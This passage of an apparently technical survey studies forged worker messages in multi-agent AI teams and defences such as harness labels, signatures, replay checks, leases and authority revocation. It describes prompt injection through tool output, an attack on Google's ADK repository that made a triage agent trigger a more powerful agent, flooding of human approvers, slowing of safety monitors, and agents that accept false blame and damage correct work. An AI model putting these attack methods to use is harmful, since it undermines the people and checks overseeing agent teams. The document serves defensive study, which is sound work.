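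To trace such attacks, Laws and colleagues kept a signed record of every step and gave it to an auditor, a program that combines checks of the record with a language model's judgement. Across 13 kinds of attack, the auditor's list of suspects included the malicious agent 98 per cent of the time. But for four of those kinds, the list always included an honest agent too. When one agent rejects another's message as invalid, the record can't show whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is lying about a good one, so the auditor lists both as suspects. Laws and colleagues expect the malicious agent to appear in more of these disputes over time. That is little help to an orchestrator deciding whether to stop B in the middle of one job.

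The language model's judgement also depends on what it is asked. In one attack, the malicious agent asked another agent for its stored memories. When asked which agent was responsible for the team's wrong answer, a model identified the attacker only 14 per cent of the time. It was instructed to name someone in every case, so it presumably blamed an honest agent in most of the others. When asked about malicious goals instead, it identified the attacker every time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that a team's failure often has several plausible explanations rather than a single root cause.

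Even the better prompt told the model that exactly one agent was malicious and required it to choose one if none stood out. That suits an investigation after a known attack, but it can't measure how often the auditor would accuse someone in an entirely honest team. The attackers in the study also couldn't forge messages from other agents. But when an orchestrator receives a suspicious message in B's name, the name may be false and every worker may be honest.

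## Proving which agent sent a message

About twenty years ago, network engineers faced a similar problem, because an outsider could forge a message that ended somebody else's connection. They fixed much of it with software that checks each message automatically. Agent teams can borrow several of these fixes, but the attack in the migration example is harder to catch because the attacker's text arrives inside a genuine report from worker A.

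### Forged disconnections on Wi-Fi

When a laptop leaves a Wi-Fi network, it sends a short "deauthentication" message to the access point, the radio that links it to the network. In the original design, the message contained the sender's address but no proof that it came from that address. Anyone within radio range could therefore send one with the laptop's address, and the access point would disconnect the laptop.

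In *802.11 Denial-of-Service Attacks*, Bellardo and Savage (2003) tried this on a small network where four computers were transferring large files. An eight-second attack on one computer halted its transfer, which took more than a minute to return to its earlier speed because the computer first searched for other access points and the file server was resending data less often.

Protected management frames, defined in the IEEE 802.11w standard, let a laptop and an access point check who sent a disconnection message. The two agree on secret keys when they connect, and each uses the keys to protect its disconnection messages. An attacker without the keys can't produce a valid message, so the receiver discards the forgery. *A Software-Defined Testbed for Quantifying Deauthentication Resilience in Modern Wi-Fi Networks* (Carbajal and Jodeiri Akbarfam, 2026) reports attacks on five network configurations,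 five times each, with three devices connected. The attack disconnected every device on the three configurations without protected frames, typically in under 0.3 seconds, and no devices on the two with them.

However, *On the Robustness of Wi-Fi Deauthentication Countermeasures* (Schepers, Ranganathan and Vanhoef, 2022) describes several ways around the protection. The standard required devices to accept unprotected disconnection messages until they had installed their keys, so an attacker could still interrupt a laptop while it was connecting. Some software accepted replayed copies of protected messages. An attacker could also make Linux computers disconnect by forging a beacon (the access point's regular announcement) with an invalid bandwidth setting.

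The beacon attack is the closest to wrongful termination, because false information about the network makes the computer disconnect itself, without the attacker forging a disconnection message. Similarly, even if a developer made it impossible to forge a command to stop worker B, an attacker could still forge a report that gives the orchestrator a reason to stop B.

Bellardo and Savage also tested a defence that needs no keys. The access point waited ten seconds before acting on a disconnection message, and ignored the message if the laptop sent more data during that time. A laptop that had really disconnected would not send more data. With this delay, the attack had almost no visible effect.

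### Guessing the number that resets a connection

TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, gives the data it sends sequence numbers so that the receiver can put it in order. Either computer can abort the connection with a "reset" packet. To forge one, an attacker elsewhere on the internet has to know both computers' addresses and port numbers and guess a sequence number that the receiver will accept.

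There are 2^32 sequence numbers, or about 4.3 billion. Under the original rules, though, the receiver accepted a reset with any number in its current window, the range of numbers it was ready to receive. The attacker therefore needed only one guess per window, and on average had to try half of the windows:

average number of guesses = 2^32 / (2 × window size) = 2^31 / window size

With a window of 32,768, this is 65,536 packets. *Improving TCP's Robustness to Blind In-Window Attacks* (Ramaiah, Stewart and Dalal, 2010) considered that feasible at the speeds of the time. *Defending TCP Against Spoofing Attacks* (Touch, 2007) warned that the danger grows with the square of a connection's bandwidth. Faster connections tend to use larger windows and let an attacker send more guesses per second.

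In RFC 5961, Ramaiah and colleagues remedy this by having the receiver reset the connection only if the number is exactly the next one it expects. If the number is in the window but not exact, the receiver sends a "challenge" containing the connection's current state. If the other computer really has closed the connection, it replies with another reset that has the right number, and otherwise it carries on as before.

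The average number of guesses therefore rises to 2^31, or about 2.1 billion. An attacker sending 65,536 packets per second would now need about nine hours, even if the correct number never changed during the attack.

This protection fails against an attacker who can read the traffic and copy the number. Ramaiah and colleagues conclude that only cryptographic protection of the packets defends fully against such an attacker.

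Worker names in an agent team are far easier to guess than sequence numbers. For each job, a harness could give B a long random identifier that the writer of a forum post could not know. This would help only if the orchestrator or the harness rejected messages without the identifier, including those that identify B only as "the migration worker".

### Signed and unsigned orders

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, though some may be traitors. Suppose a commander orders one lieutenant to attack, and a second lieutenant then reports that the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander gave contradictory orders or the second lieutenant is lying.

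Lamport and colleagues proved that with unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal, so it takes at least four generals to cope with one traitor. If nobody can forge signatures, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. To claim that the commander ordered a retreat, the second lieutenant would have to produce that order with the commander's signature. If he could, the commander must have signed two contradictory orders.

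An orchestrator that reads A's report is in much the same position as the first lieutenant, because A is telling it what B supposedly said. If B signed all its messages, the orchestrator could ask A for the signed original, and A would have none to show. The orchestrator would then know that B's supposed statement was unproven, but not whether A was lying or had been fooled by a web page.

### Labels written by the harness

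Many agent systems have no proof of which agent sent a message. Hossain and colleagues report that agents often identify one another by role descriptions and conversational context, and that their messages typically have no cryptographic authentication.

If one harness runs the whole team, the simplest improvement is for the harness to label each message with the sender's name. The harness started every worker, so it can identify the session that produced a message without relying on a name in the text. It also has to keep the label where workers can't forge it by writing text, for example in a separate field. Claude Code already does some of this.

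In the migration example, the label shows that the whole report came from A, even if the forum passage looks like a separate message from B. The label helps most when the attacker wants the real B to look like an impostor, because it shows which message came from B's session.

Proving which agent sent a message helps less with a forged report of failure. Worker A might honestly report that worker B has broken a file they both use, so the orchestrator can't ignore everything one worker reports about another. But the orchestrator can treat the report as A's claim about B and check it.

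Lee and Tiwari proposed labels of this kind early on, in *Prompt Infection* (2024). They showed that an injected prompt could copy itself from agent to agent, and suggested tagging messages that came from agents, alongside other defences. Their tests used models that are now far out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

### Separate channels for quoted material

A label on the whole report doesn't separate A's findings from the forum passage. A harness could separate them by giving the report one field for A's conclusions and another for quotations. To quote a page, A would specify a document and a range of lines, and the harness would insert the text with the web address it recorded when A opened the page. The orchestrator would then receive the forged message with the address of a public forum attached.

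A stricter harness could keep all quotations out of the orchestrator's context. If the orchestrator needed information from a page, it could query a worker that has no power to stop any agent.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* gives some support for separate channels. The agents it tested were told to reject unauthorised requests, but couldn't reliably tell injected instructions from genuine messages when both arrived as text in the same channel. Dabirsiaghi's finding that separate role fields protected summaries against forged user messages also supports them. However, neither study tested worker reports split in this way.

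The attack can still get through if A paraphrases the passage. The claim that B has failed then appears as one of A's own conclusions, so the harness has no quotation to label. The harness could instead mark everything A writes after opening the forum post as possibly influenced by a stranger. But A's job is to read public web pages, so nearly all of its report would carry the mark, and the orchestrator would learn little from it.

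### Fixed message formats

A harness can also restrict what workers report. It might keep a status entry for each worker, with a few permitted values such as "working", "finished" and "failed", and accept changes to B's entry only from B's session. Even if A believed the forum post, it could not change B's status to "failed". Software that starts C once B has finished could then read B's entry and ignore the text of A's report.

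AttestMCP, a scheme from *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), takes a similar approach to tools. At the start of a session, before any untrusted text enters the agent's context, the software makes a table of the tools the agent may use and the arguments it may pass to them. The agent can't add to it later, whatever it reads. A separate code, computed with a secret key, shows where each request came from and that nobody altered it on the way.

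The scheme separates who sent a message from what the sender is allowed to do, and the migration team needs to check both. A did send the report, but its job gives it no authority to change B's status.

Fixed formats make a team less flexible because a worker may have no way to report an unforeseen problem, and handling such problems is a main reason to have an orchestrator. Developers can add a free-text field for details, but an attacker's message can then be included in that field. Checking that a message has the right fields also doesn't show that its contents are true.

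### Signatures and replayed messages

The sender's software computes a digital signature from the message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that it hasn't changed since. A simpler method, called HMAC, uses one secret key that both sides share.

Signatures add little when one harness delivers every message and labels its sender. They are more useful when workers run on different companies' servers and no single harness sees all the traffic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several standard ways to establish an agent's identity, including signed tokens and certificates. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes signed envelopes that protect a message's contents as it passes through several agents. If A forwarded a message from B in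 such an envelope, the orchestrator could check it without trusting A, but a paraphrase would have no valid signature from B.

The worker should not be able to read the private key, because an injection might cause the model to reveal it. In *PCM*, no agent holds a signing key. A separate program signs each message on behalf of the run that sent it.

A signature remains valid when someone copies the message. Suppose agent B loses access to the files at 10:00, reports this truthfully, and regains access five minutes later. If an attacker resends the signed report at 10:30, the signature is still valid even though the report is no longer true.

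*aiAuthZ* (2026) shows how software can prevent this, although it protects messages from users and not from workers. Each message comes with an HMAC code computed over five items: the user, the session, a fingerprint of the content, the time, and a random number used only once. The receiving software makes three checks:

1. The time must be within 300 seconds of the present.
2. The code must match the five items.
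3. The random number must be new.

The time limit alone would reject the copy of B's report sent at 10:30, but not one sent at 10:04. The random number is needed to reject the 10:04 copy.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) describes a similar protection for traffic between an agent and its model provider. The protection ties each message to a session, a turn and a direction, so an attacker can't reuse the message elsewhere in the conversation. B's messages would also need a job identifier, so that a message reporting a failure in last week's migration couldn't count against B this week.

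The attacker in the migration example probably can't replay B's signed messages, because someone who only posts on a forum never sees them. Replay is a greater risk if the team publishes its logs or if the attacker can read its network traffic.

*PCM* also addresses the fact that a signature proves who sent a message but not that its claims are true. Its method attaches records from a log that the agent can't write to. If B reported that a test had failed, the message would include a record of the test. If A falsely claimed that B had reported a failure, the receiving software could demand a record of B's message, which wouldn't exist. It is difficult to agree on exactly what each record proves. *PCM* describes gaps in these rules, including one involving names that agents chose for themselves, that could let a sender prove a false claim or make two checkers disagree.

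### A test of signing in a six-agent team

*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, which Paul and Nandy presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is the most direct test of message signing. They built a team of agents to analyse financial documents. It had an orchestrator and five other agents that retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and produced the output. The attacker controlled some of the content the agents processed, but not the agents themselves. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted scope.

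Paul and Nandy tested 14 kinds of attack, with 50 injected texts for each. Three arrived in the user's input, four in the output of tools, and four in messages between agents. The other three manipulated how the orchestrator assigned tasks, combined results or ended the work. In one attack between agents, an agent's output imitated the format of system messages to gain the receiver's trust. This worked 34 per cent of the time. It is the closest of the 14 to a forged worker message, although it imitated the system rather than another worker.

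They then added four defences, one at a time and together. In the signing defence, every message between agents carried a signature and a provenance record listing the message's author, source task and earlier contributors. The receiver checked the signature first and set aside unsigned messages. The sanitisation defence checked the format and length of messages and used a small classifier to look for instructions among the data. Another defence limited each agent to the tools its role required, and the last monitored communication for unusual patterns.

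| Where the attack came from | Instructions only | Signing added | Sanitisation added | All four added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| Tool output | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 28% | 18% | 22% | 3.4% |

Signing reduced the success of attacks between agents by 91 per cent and added only 3 milliseconds per message, but it made no difference to attacks through tool output. In the migration example, the forged message first enters the team through tool output, when A opens the forum post. The 91 per cent reduction is therefore much less reassuring for B than it seems.

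It is also unclear why signing worked so well. One of the four attacks between agents involved a compromised agent that put instructions in its own output. The agent's software would normally sign that output like any other, so the signature would be valid. Chu makes the same point about signing in general. Paul and Nandy argue that signing worked because injected instructions can't forge a signature, but the attacker wouldn't need to forge one in that case.

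Paul and Nandy credit signing with preventing three of the four attacks between agents. The fourth, in which very long replies push the receiver's instructions out of its context, succeeded 28 per cent of the time before signing. If signing had left this rate unchanged and reduced the other three to zero, the average across the four would be 7 per cent, well above the reported 2.8 per cent. Signing must therefore have reduced the fourth attack too, but the paper doesn't explain how. The provenance record may have helped, but Paul and Nandy didn't test signatures without it.

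The overall result has a smaller discrepancy. Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent, but averaging their category results the same way for both figures gives 31.2 and 3.2 per cent.

The tests used three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and the reported rate for each attack is the highest among the three. The starting rates are therefore closer to a worst case for old models than to what a current team would face. However, the injected texts were fixed, and an attacker who adapted to the defences might do better. None of the attacks was designed to get an honest worker stopped.

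### The Google ADK case

In 2026, security researchers found an attack that got through even though the check on the sender's identity worked as designed. It involved the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of tools for building agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), written for the security company Pillar Security, describes the case.

The repository had an agent that sorted code changes proposed by the public and could read proposals, label them and post comments. Other, more powerful agents were meant only for trusted people, who could start them by posting a comment that began with a particular command. The software first checked whether the account that posted the comment belonged to a trusted person, such as a maintainer.

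The sorting agent posted its comments from an ordinary user account with "collaborator" status, which was enough to pass the check. An outsider could use text in a proposed change to get the sorting agent to post the command, and the software would then start the more powerful agent with the outsider's instructions. Lisichkin demonstrated this attack in a copy of the setup. The first attempts failed, but the attack worked when the request looked like a normal step in the repository's procedure.

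Lisichkin argued that an attacker could then edit trusted people's comments and post a false approval, making a malicious change appear to have passed review. Google accepted the report in June 2026 and had made the repository more secure by 9 July. It declined to pay a reward because the attacker would still have had to trick a maintainer into merging the change. Lisichkin found a similar problem in a newer automation that wrote code fixes, and Google confirmed on 21 July that it was fixed.

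The sorting agent's own account posted the comment, so nobody forged the agent's identity. The check established which account posted it but not who originated its content, so signing the comment would have made no difference.

Unlike wrongful termination, the attack started an agent instead of stopping one, and the sorting agent obeyed the attacker. But the migration team has the same weakness, because A's report contains a stranger's words even though it has a correct label and could have a valid signature.

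Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own identity with narrow permissions, and requiring a check that an injection can't forge before any agent can trigger a more powerful one. In the migration team, A's identity would allow it to submit research but not to trigger any action against B.

### When the orchestrator ignores a correct label

Even if the harness labels the forum passage correctly, the orchestrator may not give the label enough weight. Ye and colleagues found that models could internally represent text as the user's because of its style, even when tags marked it as tool output. Similarly, an orchestrator might stop B as a precaution because a passage sounds like B reporting a compromise, even though the passage is labelled as a forum quotation. A stronger model would probably make this mistake less often, but labels can't rule it out because they only inform the model's decision.

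Software can enforce identity without relying on the model. In *aiAuthZ*, every tool call must refer to a current, verified message from the user, so a claim elsewhere that the owner approved an action can't authorise it. *aiAuthZ* presents this as a defence against the kind of impersonation in *Agents of Chaos*, where a researcher adopted the name of an agent's owner.

This would stop an outsider from giving orders in the user's name, but it would not protect B. The user did ask for the migration, and the orchestrator does have permission to stop workers, so its request to stop B would pass every identity check. To catch the problem, the harness would also have to check the reason for the stop.

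## Checking before stopping, and recovering afterwards

To check the reason for stopping worker B, and to limit the damage if that reason is wrong, the harness could follow a procedure with five steps:

1. Ask the worker for its status, using the harness's internal identifier for it.
2. Compare the claim with records that the worker did not write.
3. Remove the worker's permissions, or pause it, before ending its process.
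4. Require a second check if the stop would be costly.
5. Save the worker's state so that it or a replacement can resume.

Nobody seems to have tested such a procedure against forged worker messages. Asking the worker and checking the records are general engineering practice. Researchers have tested parts of the other steps, but against different problems, such as pauses that don't take effect. In the test closest to a forged worker message, a security system for supercomputers rejected a false report of hardware tampering.

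### Asking B directly

The harness gave B's session an internal identifier when it started B. A question sent to that identifier reaches the real B, and the harness can confirm that the answer came from the same session. Whoever wrote the forum post can't intercept the question or the answer.

The orchestrator should ask a neutral question, because a falsely accused worker may damage correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* gave 14 models 365 tasks in which they could not check the accusation locally. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the blame in 3.5 per cent of runs and Qwen 3.5 9B in 69 per cent. Depending on the model, agents did damage in 12.5 to 60 per cent of runs. Accusations from someone in authority, such as a team lead, led to more damage than the other kinds of pressure tested. An orchestrator has similar authority over B, so "How many files have you converted?" is safer than "Why did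 the migration fail?" B might do better than these agents because it can test its own code.

B may take a while to answer. In Claude Code, it would not see the question until its current tool call ended, so a short silence is weak evidence that something is wrong.

### Checking records that B did not write

The harness can log every message B's session sends and every tool B uses, and version control can record changes to the code. If B's session never sent the message, the message is no evidence against B. The probability that B is compromised then returns to what it was before the message arrived, which is usually too low to justify stopping B.

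The table applies both checks to the forgeries in the migration example, 40 minutes into the job.

| What the message in B's name contains | B's answer | The harness's records | Does the attack survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report that B has finished | B is still working | 60 of 100 files converted | No |
| A report that B has failed | B is working normally | B saved a file a minute ago | No |
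| A report that B is compromised | B denies it, as a compromised worker might | B never sent the report | Only if the orchestrator stops B as a precaution |
| A request for passwords | B denies sending it, as a compromised worker might | B never sent the request | Only if the orchestrator ignores the records |
| A change of plan, meant to make the real B look like an impostor | B is following the original plan | All of B's messages follow the original plan | No |

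The false report that B is compromised is the hardest to dismiss, because the orchestrator can't easily tell from the records whether B is safe, even if they show that B didn't send the report. The orchestrator could check which files and pages B has opened, but this takes longer. *PropGuard* (2026), a defence for agent teams, has a model examine a suspect agent's response, memory, incoming messages and tool results to decide whether the problem began with the agent, a message or a tool. Here the model should trace the passage to the page that A opened, but it could make mistakes because it also reads the attacker's text.

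Records help only if the orchestrator uses them. In the file-deletion run from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, the record contradicted two workers, but the orchestrator kept both in charge. A harness could instead reject any stop request that doesn't cite a relevant record.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* tested a similar rule for destructive edits. Before deleting or reversing verified work, agents had to present new evidence that others could check. Giving agents this rule as an instruction reduced the share of runs with damage from 42 to 13 per cent across two models and four harnesses. The share fell to 12 per cent when the harness blocked destructive tool calls unless the agent presented such evidence or the user confirmed. The rule might work equally well for stopping workers, but the study didn't test that.

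### Removing permissions before ending the process

A compromised worker could leak a password while the orchestrator is still checking. If B has access to anything that sensitive, the harness should restrict B before asking it questions. The harness could cut off B's network access but let it keep converting files and answering messages. Pausing B completely would prevent more kinds of harm, but then B couldn't answer.

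*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends revoking agents' credentials, isolating affected machines and blocking outgoing traffic. These measures can stop an attack before anyone fully understands it. They are standard practice after a break-in, where false alarms matter less than they do here.

Pausing an agent doesn't always stop everything it is doing. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the controls of six widely used agent frameworks. Five could pause a run until a person approved an action, but in all five, another action in the same step could run during the pause, so the person couldn't prevent it by refusing. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 331 independent actions scheduled for later steps did.

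Cancellation had a similar gap. In the five Python frameworks, an action that a tool had started on a separate thread could still take effect after the software reported the run as cancelled.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every action with an outside effect must pass through. It holds actions during a pause and blocks those that a person rejects. In tests with four models on tasks chosen to trigger the problem, actions went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs without SoundGate and in none with it. The protection fails if a tool bypasses SoundGate, because that tool can still act while B is supposedly paused.

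### Making sure that delegated work has stopped

Suppose B asks an outside service to publish the new version of the company's application, and the service puts the request in a queue. The orchestrator then cancels B, revokes its login and sees its process end. The service may still publish the new version, because it had already accepted the request.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a protocol for confirming that no such work remains. It removes a grant of authority, such as the permission that B was working under, and doesn't evict an agent or a process. It works as follows:

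1. A central ledger permanently retires the grant, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Zhu and Wang call this the cut.
2. The system finds every task, credential and queued message that depends on the grant. Work that a different grant also authorises may continue, but only after an explicit switch to that grant.
3. Each outside service installs a "fence", a check that rejects later requests made under the retired grant. The service also issues receipts for relevant requests it accepted before the fence was in place.
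4. The system accounts for every message in transit between services, which the recipient must have accepted, rejected or allowed to expire.
5. Each service signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports. It concludes that the grant can cause no further actions, that known work remains, or that the evidence is insufficient.

A timeout never counts as success. If a service can't list its pending work or install a fence, the verifier reports insufficient evidence.

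The protocol depends on 11 assumptions. Nine concern safety, including that the system knows every service the work could reach, that every protected action passes through a fence, and that nobody can forge the records. The other two ensure that the process finishes, and one of them is that services eventually respond. If a service stays unreachable, the protocol may never confirm that the work has stopped, but it won't confirm this falsely.

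Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 scenarios on a local system, with no real outside services. In the main comparison, a process had already scheduled an action before the controller intervened. The action went through in both runs with cancellation alone and in the single run with a cut but no fence. A cut and a fence together blocked it in both runs. The fence also held after a restart and against a process with outdated information. A separate checking program confirmed all 17 results and rejected 44 altered records. The mechanism worked as designed in a small simulation, but real services would need to provide fences and receipts, and many may not.

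The protocol doesn't check whether B should lose its authority. If the orchestrator retires B's grant because of a forged message, the fences will reject B's legitimate requests too. Nobody can reactivate a retired grant, so B would need a new one. A developer should use a temporary restriction while checking a claim and save the full protocol for a confirmed compromise.

### Leases and signed evidence

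A supercomputer job usually consists of many parallel processes, called ranks. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes software from the company Enclawed that supervises each rank while it runs. In some tests, every rank was an AI agent.

Each machine has a hardware device that holds a secret key. The rank's supervisor regularly sends a "heartbeat", a status message that the device signs and that indicates whether the device has detected tampering. The heartbeat goes to several coordinators, which are programs that maintain a shared record. If it is clean, they respond with a lease, which is permission to keep acting for a few seconds. If the lease lapses, the supervisor pauses the rank until a new lease arrives.

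The system can evict both nodes (ranks or machines) and coordinators. It evicts a node only if it has one of three grounds:

- a tampering report signed with the node's own key
- an administrator's signed approval
- the node's failure to renew its lease for a set period

To evict a coordinator, it needs two contradictory statements with that coordinator's signature. A claim by another party is never enough.

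With four coordinators, at least three must agree on each new entry in the record. If two fail, the record stops growing, leases lapse and every rank pauses. The system doesn't count the pause towards eviction. Metere assumes that attackers can't extract keys from the devices and that fewer than a third of the coordinators are faulty. If a third or more are faulty, the system may stop working, but Metere designed it to stop safely.

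The main attack tests used a 16-rank job on one computer, with four coordinators and scripted attackers. All 12 scenarios ended as intended. In the most relevant one, an outsider signed a tampering report about a healthy rank with their own key. The coordinators rejected the report and the rank kept running. Replaying 623 old heartbeats renewed no leases. When Metere shut down two coordinators, all 16 ranks paused 3.2 seconds later, and they resumed 1.3 seconds after the coordinators restarted.

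Under a similar rule, the migration team's harness could stop B only on evidence from B's own session. A forum post couldn't supply that evidence, so all three routes would fail. But the rule would also protect a worker that really was following injected instructions, since its hardware would be intact. In one of Metere's tests, three agents followed planted instructions and tried to start unauthorised jobs, yet kept their leases throughout. A separate policy check denied all 24 planted launches over five runs and allowed all 108 legitimate ones.

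Removing a manipulated agent would therefore require an administrator's approval. If the orchestrator can give that approval, a forged message can still mislead it into approving the removal.

Leases can also pause honest workers by accident. In one attempted test, about 28 nodes tried to renew their leases at once through a single device that could make only about 20 signatures a second, and eight ranks paused for about a second. Every eviction cancels all current leases, so an attacker who could trigger evictions repeatedly might cause such pauses across the whole team.

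### A second check for costly stops

Pausing B is easy to reverse, but deleting its 60 converted files may not be. The harness could let the orchestrator pause B freely but require a second opinion before it deletes B's work or permanently closes B. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) recommends a related rule: when a decision needs a person, the time allowed for an answer should depend on how long the action remains reversible. Besanson tested the paper's framework only on a simulated purchasing task.

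The second opinion could come from another model, but that model should see the harness's records and not just A's report. Otherwise it might make the same mistake as the orchestrator.

Asking a person for approval is less reliable than it seems, because approvals become routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably safe, but people often miss the dangerous ones. According to Hyrax, a blog that summarised Anthropic's test, people blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

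In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40 to 67 per cent of prompts for actions that went beyond the agent's task, depending on how the study managed permissions. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure.

These studies concern actions an agent proposes, not requests to stop a worker. People may be even less likely to refuse a request to stop a supposedly compromised worker, because it looks like a safety measure.

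### Checks that an attacker can trigger repeatedly

An attacker can also wear a reviewer down with repeated requests. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), flooding a simulated human approver with requests succeeded every time when the system had no limits. Limiting the number of requests, with a lockout after several refusals, reduced the success rate to 45 to 60 per cent. An attacker might similarly use many forum posts to make the orchestrator keep asking a person whether to stop B.

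An attacker can slow down the models that check other agents. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planted text that made safety models write 13 to 63 times as many tokens as normal. In complete agent systems, the text increased delays by up to 148 times, and one document could hold up other agents that shared the same safety model. Some systems also let actions through when the check ran out of resources.

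A stop procedure has the same difficulty when a check times out. If the harness then stops B, an attacker can get B stopped just by slowing the check. If the harness restores B's full permissions, a compromised worker can use the delay to escape the restriction. The safest default is probably to keep B's permissions limited and let it continue any work that doesn't need the withheld permissions.

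Automatic retries can also end in termination. In *AgentSys* (2026), when a safety check denies a worker's tool call, the system removes anything resembling an instruction from the text the worker has just read and restarts that part of the task. If the worker uses up its retries, it terminates and returns an error. Text that kept triggering denials could therefore end worker A's subtask without mentioning worker B, although the orchestrator would receive an error that correctly pointed to A.

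### Saving state for a restart

If the harness saves B's work after every tenth file, an abrupt stop loses at most about five minutes of conversion, since B converts two files a minute. A replacement would still need ten minutes to read the code, unless B had also saved notes on its plan.

The saved state has to include the files that the agent was editing. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents' progress. Some save the conversation and the list of completed tasks but not those files. A replacement for B might therefore start with a progress record that doesn't match the code.

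Systems also differ in what they do on restart. LangGraph reruns every step after the chosen save point, including tool calls, while CrewAI skips tasks that the saved record lists as complete. Repeating a file conversion may be harmless, but publishing an application twice may cause problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a careless restore can also bring back authority that should have expired. For example, if the harness had removed B's network access, restoring an earlier state might give it back.

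*AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's files and context together and takes earlier tool results from a log instead of rerunning the tools. The agent can also write a note about what it has learned and carry it into the restored state. Rewinding the orchestrator to a point before it read A's report would remove the forged message from its context. But if the orchestrator's note recorded that B had failed, the false claim would be back in its context.

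A complete save can still be unsafe to use. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a consistent snapshot may contain an outdated plan or a document that failed validation. If the orchestrator suspected that B was compromised, C should test the 60 files before a replacement builds on them. Those tests would probably catch broken code, but they could miss a well-hidden backdoor.

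There is little evidence on how well recovery works in practice. *Always-On Agents* found that none of 27 relevant works reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption, how much state was lost or what resources recovery required. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), another survey, lists isolation between agents and recovery of saved state among the less systematically studied defences.

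### How much danger a pause contains

Developers who favour quick action could reply that the orchestrator doesn't need to be sure about B if it only pauses B and removes its permissions. A compromised B can do little more harm, and an innocent B loses only a few minutes. Under the stopping rule, weaker evidence is enough because a mistake does little damage.

This is a good argument for pausing before terminating. In the migration example, the team loses five minutes if the orchestrator pauses B for that long and then resumes it, compared with 40 minutes if the orchestrator stops B and discards its files.

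The argument is weaker if B has already done the harm or handed work to an outside service. C may also have copied or run bad code from B before the pause.

Pausing the wrong worker doesn't contain the danger. If the orchestrator restricts worker B over a message that came from the forum, worker A keeps its permissions and still has the attacker's text in its context. Restricting both workers until the harness has traced the message may be safer, but it lets the attacker pause two workers with one post.

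Repeated pauses can add up to a serious delay. If forged messages pause B for five minutes after every ten minutes of work, B's 60 minutes of work take 85 minutes, and the team finishes after 105 minutes instead of 80. The harness could reduce the delay by blocking the forum page after the first check and refusing to pause B again over the same claim. An attacker who planted the message on several pages could still cause a new pause whenever a worker opened an unblocked one.
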